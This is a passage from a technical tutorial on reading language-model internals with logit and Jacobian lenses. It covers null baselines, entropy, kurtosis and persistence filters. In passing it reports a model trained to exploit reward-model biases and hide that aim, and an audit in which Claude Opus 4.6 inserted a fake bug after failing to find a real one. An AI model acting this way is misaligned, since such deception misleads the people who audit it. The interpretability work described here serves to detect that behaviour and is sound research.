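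The choice of matched prompt can change the conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept often reached the top of the readout. It almost never did without an instruction, which rules out accidental hits and suggests that the model was following the instruction. But the concept also reached the top on most trials when the prompt merely mentioned it, and the instruction to concentrate raised that rate only a little. Only this second comparison separates deliberate concentration from the lingering effect of mentioning the concept in the prompt.

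Comparisons with random, shuffled and matched baselines can show that a token reflects the input, but even a good matched pair can't show that the model represents the thing the token names. In a layer with rotated coordinates, for example, "Garland" could be a reliable sign of Peru. It would then beat all three baselines because it depends on Peru.

### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, but with random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with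 whether the review was positive, at the usual p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests should remove the weak correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network are a bigger problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found many of these with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. The team trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. A language model then described what each direction responds to, and the team tested how well that description identified the tokens that activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when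 the team replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that even repeats of the same word had unrelated embeddings.

The random networks kept enough information about the input words to support convincing descriptions. Their directions mostly responded to one token or a few, whereas the trained model's directions became less tied to individual tokens in later layers.

For a lens, the most useful variant is the one in which Heap and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices, because a random W_U would make every decoded word meaningless. A tuned or Jacobian lens also needs refitting, since its matrices describe the original layers. If a token still appears when the layers are randomised, it probably comes from the input words rather than from anything the model learned to compute. The null is therefore good at detecting echoes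 of the input, but it is a weak test for a word like "Garland", because a random network lacks the background components that training creates.

### How many comparisons to make

These tests need few runs. If we choose the token and the layer in advance, we can rank the real result among B null results. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong) / (B + 1)

With 20 null runs, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

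That only works if we chose the word, layer and position in advance. Suppose "Peru" reaches the top ten in 1 per cent of null readouts. A plot with 25 layers and 100 positions has 2,500 readouts, so we should expect "Peru" to appear about 25 times by chance. Anyone who scans the plot for a striking word has also searched the whole vocabulary, so the null has to include the same search, for example by recording the best rank anywhere in each shuffled plot.

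Ni and Zou avoided much of this problem by fixing the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They had planned to count hits in the top 10, but that criterion selected no layers in the first model's development data. They switched to the top 100 before any test runs, which is much easier to defend than switching after seeing the test results.

### Subtracting the background

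With enough null readouts, we can correct every token's score instead of only testing one. For each token t at layer l:

corrected score = log q_l(t) here − average log q_l(t) on unrelated texts

Here q_l(t) is the probability that the lens gives to the token. Suppose a prompt about Lima produces the following readout, using natural logarithms:

| Token | Probability here | Typical probability at this layer | Log here | Average log | Corrected score |
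|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Garland" | 0.30 | 0.25 | −1.20 | −1.39 | +0.18 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.12 | −2.30 | −2.12 | −0.18 |
| "Peru" | 0.02 | 0.0001 | −3.91 | −9.21 | +5.30 |

"Garland" ranks first before the correction, but it is only 1.2 times as probable as usual. "Peru" is 200 times as probable as usual, so the correction moves it to the top. The baseline is an average of log probabilities rather than probabilities, which keeps a few texts about Peru from dominating the baseline for "Peru".

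This subtraction removes any constant advantage, but it does not correct for long rows in W_U, which make a token's score vary more without necessarily raising its average. Suppose the fragment "vah" has a probability of 0.001 here and typically 0.00001, for a corrected score of 4.6. If its log probability has a standard deviation of 3 across unrelated texts, that score is only 1.5 standard deviations above average. If "Peru" has a corrected score of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 1, it is 5.3 standard deviations above its average. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore separates two tokens that subtraction alone leaves close together.

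The correction can also be made before decoding, by subtracting the average activation. Tuomi did this for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", using the average of 100 prose sentences of the same length. At layer 24, the top token changed from "not" to "delicious". At layer 20 it was still "not", whereas subtracting a matched prompt's activation had revealed food words much earlier. Subtracting an average over general prose removes what all prose shares, but little of what is specific to this kind of sentence.

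If the texts used for the correction are all about South America, the correction will also remove "Peru". It also lowers the score of "the" even when the model is about to write it. A corrected readout therefore shows what is unusual about an activation, which may not be what the model is most likely to write.

Another approach compares words within the same readout. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". This cancels anything that affects all words equally, but not a built-in preference for "fictional". On ordinary conversations and coding sessions, the score centred near 1.0 instead of zero, so the two test-related words were typically about 2.7 times as probable as the control words. Some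 of those conversations may have been about fiction, but a constant preference in the lens would raise the score in the same way. The team therefore needed ordinary use as a baseline, and the highest-scoring evaluations were two to three units above it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses both kinds of subtraction, comparing words about evaluation with control words and with words about deployment.

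### Which layers have something to read

Comparing a lens with a null at each layer also shows where the lens stops being informative. Gurnee and colleagues used a null to count how many Jacobian-lens directions are active at once in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rebuilt each activation from a growing set of these directions, and stopped when adding another improved the reconstruction less than adding a direction from a random set of the same size. The count was near zero in the first third of the model, then rose to a plateau of about 25.

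Three other measurements change at similar depths. First, the team measured how similar each token's lens direction was to every other token's, and compared these patterns of similarity between layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle section and a short final one. Second, they counted the dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens's directions. This number was small in the early layers, rose sharply at the start of the middle block, and rose again near the output. Third, they measured how often the lens's top tokens included the model's actual next token. This almost never happened in the early layers, became slowly more common through the middle, and was much more common in the last few layers.

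The team uses these results, the kurtosis of the logits, and how long top tokens persist across positions to estimate where the decoder returns coherent content. They place these workspace layers between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model. The boundaries are approximate because the team sampled 25 layers, spaced about 4 per cent of the depth apart. They also say that the sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

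Some of these measurements are better evidence than others of what the layers contain. The similarity blocks and the number of dimensions come from the lens's directions alone, so they describe the decoder rather than the activations it reads. The next-token measure uses activations, but the Jacobian lens predicts the output poorly even where it works well. The count of active directions is the most relevant measurement because it compares real activations with a null, but it can only count content that lies along the lens's directions.

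The percentages are also only a starting point for other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* applies them directly, which gives layers 24 to 58 of the 63 for which it has a fitted lens. Fixing the range this way prevents anyone from choosing the layers that happen to give the best result. Ni and Zou instead used development data to choose layers 23 to 30 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B and 17 to 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They used different rules for the two models and looked for one specific kind of content, so their ranges don't contradict Anthropic's, but they do show that a layer at the same relative depth can be useful in one model and not in another.

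### An empty layer or a blind lens

When a layer's readouts are no better than the null baseline, the layer is underdetermined for that lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't settle why this happens in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, perhaps because such content takes several layers to form. Or they may hold such content in a form the Jacobian lens can't read, because its matrix has to approximate everything between those layers and the output.

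There is clear evidence from other models that a lens can miss content. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports accuracies of about 0.05 to 0.08 when decoding middle layers with the logit lens, and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map. The learned map also made one completion, from "best" to "worst", visible six layers earlier. Some of this gain may come from the map predicting what later layers will compute, as the tuned lens does, but the map must be using information in the activation that the logit lens misses. The R-lens and the Jacobian lens, which Blank and colleagues released together, allow a cleaner comparison. According to *U-Space*, they differ only in the backward pass, yet the R-lens returns recognisable concepts from earlier layers.

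Some content may never be in a form that the unembedding matrix, W_U, can decode. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested whether the connections it had found between model components were visible in what one component writes and another reads. When it decoded the writing component through W_U, the correlation was −0.02, which suggests no connection. When it described both components in the coordinates of the reading layer, the correlation rose to 0.28 and exceeded that of a random control of the same size in 76 per cent of cases. A lens that translates everything into output words would miss these signals, even though later components may depend on them.

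A null baseline can't detect this kind of failure because it only measures how often a lens returns content that isn't there. Measuring how often a lens misses content requires a positive control, a case where we know the content is present. Ni and Zou tried one before settling on unstated links. A coordinator told the model which multiple-choice letter to report, regardless of its own answer, and they looked for the letter the model preferred. That letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases at the layer they had fixed in advance. Without this test, they might have concluded that models which change their answer under pressure no longer represent the original one.

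A probe with a control task could help settle whether early layers contain anything to read. If the probe identifies a concept at layer 20 much better than it learns shuffled labels, the layer contains information about that concept, whatever the lens returns, though the model might not use that information.

### What happens to an ambiguous input

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a change at the start of the workspace that doesn't depend on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with an artificial blend of two countries:

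input embedding = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two country names. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes smoothly from country B to country A. The team used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

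The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed the blend along unchanged, the share would equal α.

In the early layers, the share roughly followed α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. The change in α needed to move the share from 0.1 to 0.9 fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. For the most ambiguous blends, early activations were mostly near 0.5, but by the middle of the workspace they clustered around one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

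The measurement uses only activations, so it is good evidence that the model itself changes at around the depth where Jacobian-lens readouts become coherent. This makes the boundary less likely to be purely an artifact of the lens. The agreement is only approximate, because the sharpening begins well before layer 38. The inputs are also artificial, and the test covers only country names at the position where they appear.

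The early layers in this experiment clearly held information about both countries, because their activations tracked the blend closely enough for the team to measure the proportion of each. The Jacobian lens could read some of this information. It began to return the right country a few layers into the model for unambiguous inputs, but only from about layer 38 for the most ambiguous ones. At least for these inputs, an early layer can be underdetermined because the model has not yet settled on one interpretation, so a better decoder might not find a single correct word there.

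## Filtering by entropy and peakedness

A plot of lens readouts can cover dozens of layers and hundreds of positions, which is too many readouts to test one at a time. We can screen them by shape first, keeping the sharply peaked ones and discarding the flat ones. This takes no labels, matched prompts or extra runs of the model, but how well it works depends a lot on how we measure peakedness.

### Entropy, top probability and margin

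Entropy is easier to work with here in natural logarithms:

H = −(sum over tokens of p ln p)

The answer is then in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the maximum is ln 128,000, or 11.8 nats. *ConfLayers* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation by skipping layers, converts entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 − H / ln V

A simpler measure is the probability of the top token. Another is the *margin* between the top token and the runner-up, in either probability or logits. The logit difference equals ln(p₁/p₂), so it depends only on those two tokens.

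These measures can rank readouts in opposite orders. Suppose one readout gives 0.6 to a single token and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 127,999. The top token contributes −0.6 ln 0.6, or 0.31 nats, to the entropy. The others each have a probability of about 0.000003 and together contribute 0.4 × 12.68, or 5.07 nats, so the entropy is about 5.4 nats. A second readout that gives 0.25 to each of four synonyms has a lower top probability, but its entropy is also lower, at ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

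| Measure | 0.6 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.25 on each of four synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.4 nats | 1.4 nats |
| Equally likely tokens with the same entropy | 216 | 4 |
| ConfLayers confidence | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Top-token probability | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Margin in probability | 0.60 | 0 |

The synonym readout is much more confident than the single-token readout by entropy, but much less confident by top probability or margin. Nearly all the entropy of the single-token readout comes from a tail of tokens that nobody will look at, while the synonyms share a meaning and differ only in the choice of word. A filter on margin would discard the synonyms, although they may well be better evidence of a concept.

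Even the choice of entropy matters. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, also use Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable parameter α:

H_α = ln(sum of p^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1, and larger values of α give more weight to the most probable tokens. At α = 2, the entropy is 1.0 nats for the single-token readout and still 1.4 for the synonyms, so their order reverses.

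### Low entropy without content

Noise can also have low entropy, because random logits decode to a concentrated distribution if their spread is wide enough. With 128,000 tokens, random logits with a standard deviation of about 4 have roughly the same entropy as the single-token readout above. At a standard deviation of about 9, their entropy averages around 1.4 nats, as low as that of the four-synonym readout. Any entropy threshold that keeps both worked examples would also keep a lot of noise from a layer with widely spread logits.

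Top probability and margin have the same problem. When random logits have a standard deviation of 9, the largest two differ by about 2 on average, so the top token is typically several times as probable as the runner-up.

Restricting the readout to a few answers can make this worse. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asks models to judge whether news is fake by answering A or B, and tracks their confidence with the logit lens. In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter, so one of the study's two definitions of confidence keeps only A and B and rescales their probabilities to add to one. The two definitions agree closely on the study's large effects, but the rescaled one is risky for judging a single readout. If A has a probability of 0.0009 and B has 0.0001, rescaling gives A a confidence of 0.9, even though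 99.9 per cent of the original probability was on other tokens.

Entropy is more useful at the output, where training has shaped the probabilities. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features from the logit and tuned lenses. Entropy and cross-entropy at the final layer were the most important features in every model. This doesn't show that entropy can identify spurious middle-layer readouts, because a readout can be real even when the model's answer is wrong.

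### Content without low entropy

Suppose a readout gives "Peru" a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. Its entropy is 11.4 nats, close to the maximum of 11.8, so any filter on entropy would discard it. Yet "Peru" is 6,400 times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

A concept can also be spread over so many words that none of them stands out. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, deal with this by adding up the probability of a whole set of related words. They call the logarithm of the total "loudness":

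loudness = ln(sum of p over the chosen words)

The four synonyms above would have a combined probability of 1, the highest possible, despite their margin of zero.

The team tested loudness on two open models navigating grid mazes. They interrupted each model's written reasoning at many points and forced it to choose up, down, left or right. They then trained probes to predict the move from the activation at that point. For GPT-OSS-20B, the chosen set contained 446 tokens related to direction. A linear probe trained on random positions had an accuracy of 0.751 at the loudest positions and 0.655 at random ones, where guessing would score 0.25. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the team removed every position where the model had written a direction word, along with the two positions on either side.

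The team also tried using the Jacobian lens alone to predict the move, taking whichever of the four it ranked highest. At the loudest layer of GPT-OSS-20B, this was only 26.6% accurate, barely above guessing. Although the total probability on direction words was a good guide to where the activations held information about the move, the highest-ranked move was almost useless for predicting the actual one. A readout can therefore reflect real information about a topic and still rank the wrong word first.

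Loudness requires a list of words chosen in advance, so it can't be used to discover an unexpected concept. The evidence for it comes from only one kind of task, because the team's other signal, the layout of the maze, was too hard to decode to provide a second test. Its usefulness also depends on the decoder. With the logit lens, average loudness in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so it couldn't be used to choose which layers to read.

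### Neurons that change confidence but not the prediction

Models have a mechanism that changes entropy while leaving the ranking of tokens almost unchanged. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Entropy neurons add large vectors, but almost entirely in directions that W_U maps close to zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are such directions.

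These neurons work through the final normalisation. Suppose the part of the stream that W_U reads has length 3, and it gives three tokens logits of 5, 3 and 1. If entropy neurons add a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5. Normalisation scales this vector back to the standard length, which multiplies every logit by 3/5, giving 3, 1.8 and 0.6. The top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72 and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.08 bits, but the tokens' order stays the same.

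To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity, with and without letting the normalisation adjust. When the normalisation could not adjust, fixing entropy neurons lost much of its effect on the model's loss, while the effect of fixing randomly chosen neurons did not change significantly. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) further supports the explanation, reporting that removing entropy neurons had almost no effect in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm.

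The logit lens leaves out everything the last layer adds, including any reduction in confidence from these neurons. A top probability of 0.9 at a middle layer therefore doesn't mean the same thing as 0.9 at the output. An earlier activation can also have a large component in directions that W_U maps close to zero, which makes its readout flatter for reasons unrelated to the top tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This changes the tokens' relative logits, so it can change which token ranks first. In Pythia 410M, the model's output distribution tended to be closer to token frequencies when its entropy was higher.

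### Entropy profiles by model family

Ali and colleagues measured the entropy of logit-lens readouts at every layer of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They started each model from a blank prompt and averaged over the tokens it generated. The entropy profiles grouped by family more than by size, and within a family, the profiles of models with different depths lined up when plotted by relative depth.

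In GPT models, the readouts start with high entropy, which gradually falls through the layers. In Llama models, entropy starts low, rises to a long high plateau, and falls again near the end. A single entropy threshold would therefore keep many readouts from Llama's first layers and discard most of those from the middle, where we would expect more intermediate concepts. The confident early readouts are more likely to be echoes of the input or artifacts of the decoder than real predictions of the next word, since a real prediction would have to form within a few layers and then become uncertain for most of the stack.

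The team interprets a rise in entropy as the model considering more candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model eliminating some. They define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.6. Changes in entropy correlated at 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the size of this set, and neighbouring layers shared many of the same candidates. Entropy therefore tracks the breadth of the readout, but the correlation would hold even if the candidates were spurious. Neighbouring layers would also share candidates if a constant background favoured the same tokens at each.

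They then skipped layers while the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In most of the Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose did more damage than skipping layers where it fell, but one Gemma model showed the reverse. The team compared these results with skipping random layers, which controls for the number of layers removed but not for their depth. Llama's largest rise probably comes early, where entropy climbs to its plateau, and removing an early layer could severely reduce accuracy whether or not that layer adds candidates.

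### Why kurtosis helps

Excess kurtosis measures whether a few logits lie unusually far from the rest. For logits z with mean m and standard deviation s:

excess kurtosis = average of ((z − m)/s)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives extreme logits most of the weight. The average is 3 for a normal distribution, so subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a value of zero. Some papers skip the subtraction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), for example, gives the normal value as 3, so it is worth checking which version a library returns.

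Multiplying every logit by five also multiplies z − m and s by five, so their ratio stays the same. The rescaling that makes entropy misleading therefore doesn't affect kurtosis, whether it comes from the final normalisation or from entropy neurons. If the logits are normal noise, raising their standard deviation from 1 to 9 lowers the entropy of the softmax distribution from 11.3 nats to around 1.4, but their expected excess kurtosis stays at about zero.

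Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested whether kurtosis picks out meaningful directions. They took neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts, decoded the direction each one writes, and compared the kurtosis with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

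A filter based on this difference would still make many mistakes. Suppose 10 neurons in 1,000 encode a single concept, and we set the threshold at the median kurtosis of Llama's concept neurons. The filter would keep 5 of the 10, along with about 99 of the other 990. Some of those 99 may be meaningful in other ways, but high kurtosis alone would be weak evidence that a neuron encodes a single concept.

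### What kurtosis misses

Kurtosis averages over the whole vocabulary, so one token has little influence on it. A single logit x standard deviations from the mean adds about x⁴/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 128,000, a token 10 standard deviations out adds only about 0.08, and one 20 out adds about 1.25. Even 10 standard deviations is far beyond chance, since the largest of 128,000 random logits averages about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean.

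Suppose a token has a probability of 0.6 and the other logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The token's logit is then about 7 standard deviations above the mean, but it adds only 0.02 to the kurtosis. Even for independent normal logits, kurtosis has a standard deviation of √(24/V), or 0.014, across readouts. Kurtosis can therefore barely distinguish this readout from noise, although noise would produce such a high logit less than once in a million readouts.

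For single tokens, a better measure is the height of the top logit in standard deviations:

standardised top logit = (top logit − m)/s

Rescaling doesn't affect this either, and it doesn't dilute one strong token among 128,000 weak ones.

Kurtosis is better at detecting concepts that raise the scores of many tokens at once. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into learned directions, then measured the kurtosis of each direction's Jacobian-lens readout. A direction for numerical limits scored 20.9, higher than 99.9 per cent of the others. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, although the model was not about to write that word. In a vocabulary of 128,000, about 17 tokens 20 standard deviations from the mean would produce that score.

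The low-scoring directions were mostly for bookkeeping. One for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5, and one for section headings scored 0.3. Their top tokens had no apparent connection to what activated them. The team calls high kurtosis necessary for a direction to belong to the workspace but not sufficient, because directions that simply make the model write a particular token next also score highly.

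A whole activation contains many directions, so its readout will score much lower than a single direction. If one direction accounts for a share f of the variance in the logits and the rest is independent normal noise, then:

kurtosis of the readout = f² × kurtosis of the direction

At a share of 10 per cent, the direction for limits would raise the readout's kurtosis by only 0.21.

Noise can produce a score that high if the rows of W_U have different lengths. If 1 per cent of the rows were twice as long as the others, random activations would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.25, three times the contribution of a token 10 standard deviations from the mean. Avrahamy and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they searched for directions with high kurtosis. The search often ended at under-trained tokens with extreme row lengths, which they had to exclude by hand.

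The fourth power also counts very low logits the same as very high ones. A token 20 standard deviations below the mean adds 1.25, even though it will never appear in a list of top tokens. So Avrahamy and colleagues also check skewness, the average of ((z − m)/s)³, which is positive when the extreme logits are mostly high ones.

### Kurtosis by depth

Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the excess kurtosis of Jacobian-lens readouts is near zero through about the first third of the layers, then begins to rise, and falls again in the last few layers. They interpret the rise as the start of the workspace, and the near-zero values before it as a sign that the lens's directions carry essentially no meaningful content in those layers.

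The rise is good evidence that readouts stop looking like noise around that depth. The flat stretch is weaker evidence, since an isolated concept could be present and add less than 0.1. Low kurtosis can't mean a lack of content, because kurtosis also falls in the final layers, where the lens best predicts the model's next token. A threshold chosen in the middle of the model could therefore discard real readouts close to the output. The fall may occur because predicting the next token involves raising and lowering the logits of large parts of the vocabulary to suit grammar and word frequency, which would widen the whole distribution and leave fewer outliers.

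### Setting a threshold for each layer

Entropy and kurtosis both change with depth, so each layer needs its own threshold, set against a null baseline decoded with the same lens. Random vectors with the layer's mean and covariance are a better null for this than unrelated prompts, because they keep the background but have no particular content. Unrelated prompts work well for checking how often a particular word, such as "Peru", appears by chance, but their own content would raise the kurtosis baseline.

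Suppose we decode 1,000 of these vectors at each layer and use the tenth-highest kurtosis as the threshold. About 1 per cent of null readouts will pass, so a large plot will still contain some that pass by chance. If the threshold is 0.15 for layer 20 and 0.40 for layer 60, a readout with a kurtosis of 0.30 passes at layer 20 and fails at layer 60. The same method works for the standardised top logit. For entropy, the threshold is the tenth-lowest value.

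Gurnee and colleagues did something similar for their learned directions, comparing them with random directions of matched covariance. The share of directions that passed a kurtosis baseline, excluding those that simply promote the next token, began to rise at the start of the workspace and peaked at about 15 per cent.

The mean and covariance should come from the kind of text under study. Ali and colleagues could tell from entropy profiles alone whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or identifying its subject, so thresholds based on encyclopedia articles may not suit transcripts of an agent writing code.

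The threshold also needs testing on prompts where we know the intermediate concept. If it discards half the readouts that correctly contain "Mars", it is too strict to use for deleting data, though it may still help decide which readouts to examine first. If we chose "Peru" before looking at the plot, comparing its score with its scores on unrelated prompts is a more sensitive test than the shape of the whole readout, so that comparison is worth running even when the distribution is flat.

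## Filtering by persistence and late survival

Entropy and kurtosis each describe a single readout. Another filter is to check whether a token recurs nearby, since a word that ranks first at one layer and vanishes at the next looks like noise. Gurnee and colleagues used an automated auditor, a language model that investigated transcripts using Jacobian-lens readouts. They warned it that "Single-layer noise happens" and told it to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers or nearby positions. In the experiment, the auditor received readouts from only one layer, so it could compare positions but not layers.

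### What counts as persistence

A token has *persistence over layers* if it stays in the top k of the readout for m consecutive layers at one position. With k = 10 and m = 5, "Peru" passes if it is among the top ten tokens at layers 20 to 24, regardless of its rank at other layers. *Persistence over positions* applies the same test to consecutive positions at one layer. *Late survival* means the token is still near the top in the last layers or in the output.

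The value of m means little without the layer spacing. Five consecutive layers span about a sixth of the model's depth with the 25 layers that Gurnee and colleagues sample, but only about a ninth in a 36-layer model decoded at every layer.

The test can also apply to a group of related words, since one idea often appears as several synonyms. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) decodes Qwen3-8B at every generated token and counts how many of the top ten tokens come from a list of 50 English and Chinese words about falsity, such as "untrue" and "bogus". It averages the count over the whole response and over layers 16 to 28 of 36. A burst of noise at one layer barely changes this average, but a constant preference for one of the words raises it in every response. The study uses the same lens for every model it compares, so a preference built into the lens should largely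 cancel out.

### Why neighbouring layers agree

Agreement across five layers would provide five separate pieces of evidence if the layers were independent. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token that reached the top ten by chance at one layer would then have a probability of about 0.00008 of doing so at the next, and it would be practically impossible for it to do so at four more layers in a row.

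But layers are not independent, because each one adds its update to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. Suppose an activation is pure noise, and each later layer adds an update one fifth as long, at right angles to everything already there. After n updates, the cosine between the original activation and the current one is:

cosine = 1 / √(1 + 0.04n)

The correlation between activations at two layers is 0.93 after four updates and 0.85 after ten. For the logit lens, the logits at the two layers have roughly the same correlation. The top token among 128,000 random logits starts about 4.45 standard deviations above the mean. Four layers later it should be at about 4.1, where only two or three tokens would normally rank higher. Ten layers later it should be at about 3.8, or around rank 11. Noise would therefore usually pass a test that requires a token to stay in the top ten for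 five consecutive layers.

The Jacobian lens has a different matrix at each layer, but these matrices overlap too. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the notes to a public set of lenses, reports a cosine of 0.509 between the lens directions of a fully trained model and those of the same model before training, even though the untrained model has learned nothing. Subtracting the part that comes from the residual stream passing straight through lowers the cosine to 0.008. This part is in the lens at every layer, so readouts from neighbouring layers resemble each other partly because of the decoder.

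A constant background component persists even longer than noise. If it puts "Garland" first at layer 12, it is still in the stream at layer 13, and it is also present at every position. "Garland" then passes both persistence tests on every prompt, so the most persistent token in a plot may well be the least informative.

Agreement between distant layers is better evidence than agreement between nearby ones, because more of the residual stream has changed in between. But distance doesn't remove a constant background, so the test still needs a baseline.

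### Comparing run lengths with unrelated prompts

To check whether a word's persistence is specific to a prompt, we also measure it on unrelated prompts. We choose the word in advance, decode many of these prompts at the same position, and count how many consecutive layers the word stays in the top ten. Suppose "Garland" lasts eight layers on a prompt about Lima, but also lasts seven or eight on most other prompts, so that its run is normal for this model. If "Peru" lasts only four layers on the Lima prompt but almost never reaches the top ten elsewhere, its run is much better evidence that the readout reflects the prompt.

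If we found the word by scanning a plot, we have to search the comparison plots the same way. We can exclude tokens that persist on most prompts, then record the longest run by any remaining token in the plot for each unrelated prompt. Some of those runs will reflect real content in the unrelated prompts, which makes the test strict. To measure how long noise alone lasts, we could replace the activation at one layer with a random vector that has the layer's usual mean and covariance, run the remaining layers, and see how long the top token stays near the top.

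When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was in the top ten at 58 per cent of the combinations of layer and position they examined. That figure would mean little if "thinking" were common in all readouts, so they selected words by how much more often the words appeared on this prompt than on prompts unrelated to experience.

Using shuffled prompts as a baseline can also remove real content if that content is present whatever the prompt. The same team examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score responses during training, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 Jacobian-lens tokens at the start of its responses to all kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?" Comparing prompts would therefore class both words as background.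 Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version of the model trained without the hidden aim, so that version was the right baseline here.

### Persistence over positions

Positions are more independent than layers. Each position has its own residual stream, which starts from its own token, and earlier positions can influence it only through attention. So after accounting for the background, a readout that persists across five positions is usually better evidence than one that persists across five layers.

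Gurnee and colleagues measured this kind of persistence at every depth of Sonnet 4.5. They counted how often the top Jacobian-lens token at one position was also the top token a few positions later, and compared this rate with the rate after shuffling the positions. Shuffling preserves how often each token ranks first, so a token that ranks first everywhere raises both rates equally. The comparison therefore isolates the tendency of top tokens to recur nearby, which they call autocorrelation.

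Autocorrelation was near the shuffled level in the early layers. It rose sharply at about layer 38 of 100, was highest through the middle of the model, and fell back towards the shuffled level in the last few layers.

The early result suggests that the noise in Sonnet 4.5's early readouts mostly changes from one position to the next, so a persistence test should remove much of it. The test can't be used in the last layers, because readouts there are usually real but represent the next token, which is different at almost every position. The size of the peak is also partly due to the lens, which averages effects over later positions and so favours content that lasts.

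### Real content that does not last

Even in the middle layers, some real content appears only briefly. In one audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The Jacobian lens returned "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" throughout the passage where it hesitated to go ahead. A filter that requires a word to persist across positions would keep "fake" and discard "panic", even though an auditor would want to look at that comma.

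Gurnee and colleagues also measured how quickly content leaves the readout. They gave the model lists of 80 words and decoded at each comma, counting a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read were present at a time, and older ones dropped out. At a single layer, only one or two were present. When the list switched from animals to colours, colours dominated the readout as soon as the model had read the first one.

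When all the items in a list came from one category, nearly all 80 words were present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. So a persistent "whale" readout in a list of animals reflects real content, but probably the category rather than whales in particular.

Requiring a readout to persist over several layers has the same drawback. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the Jacobian lens, "21" reached first place at around layer 71, and "42" replaced it about eight layers later. With 25 sampled layers, that gap is only two readouts, so a rule that required three consecutive readouts in first place would probably discard "21". A looser cutoff, such as the top ten, would be safer because all three numbers had been rising in the ranking together since the early workspace layers.

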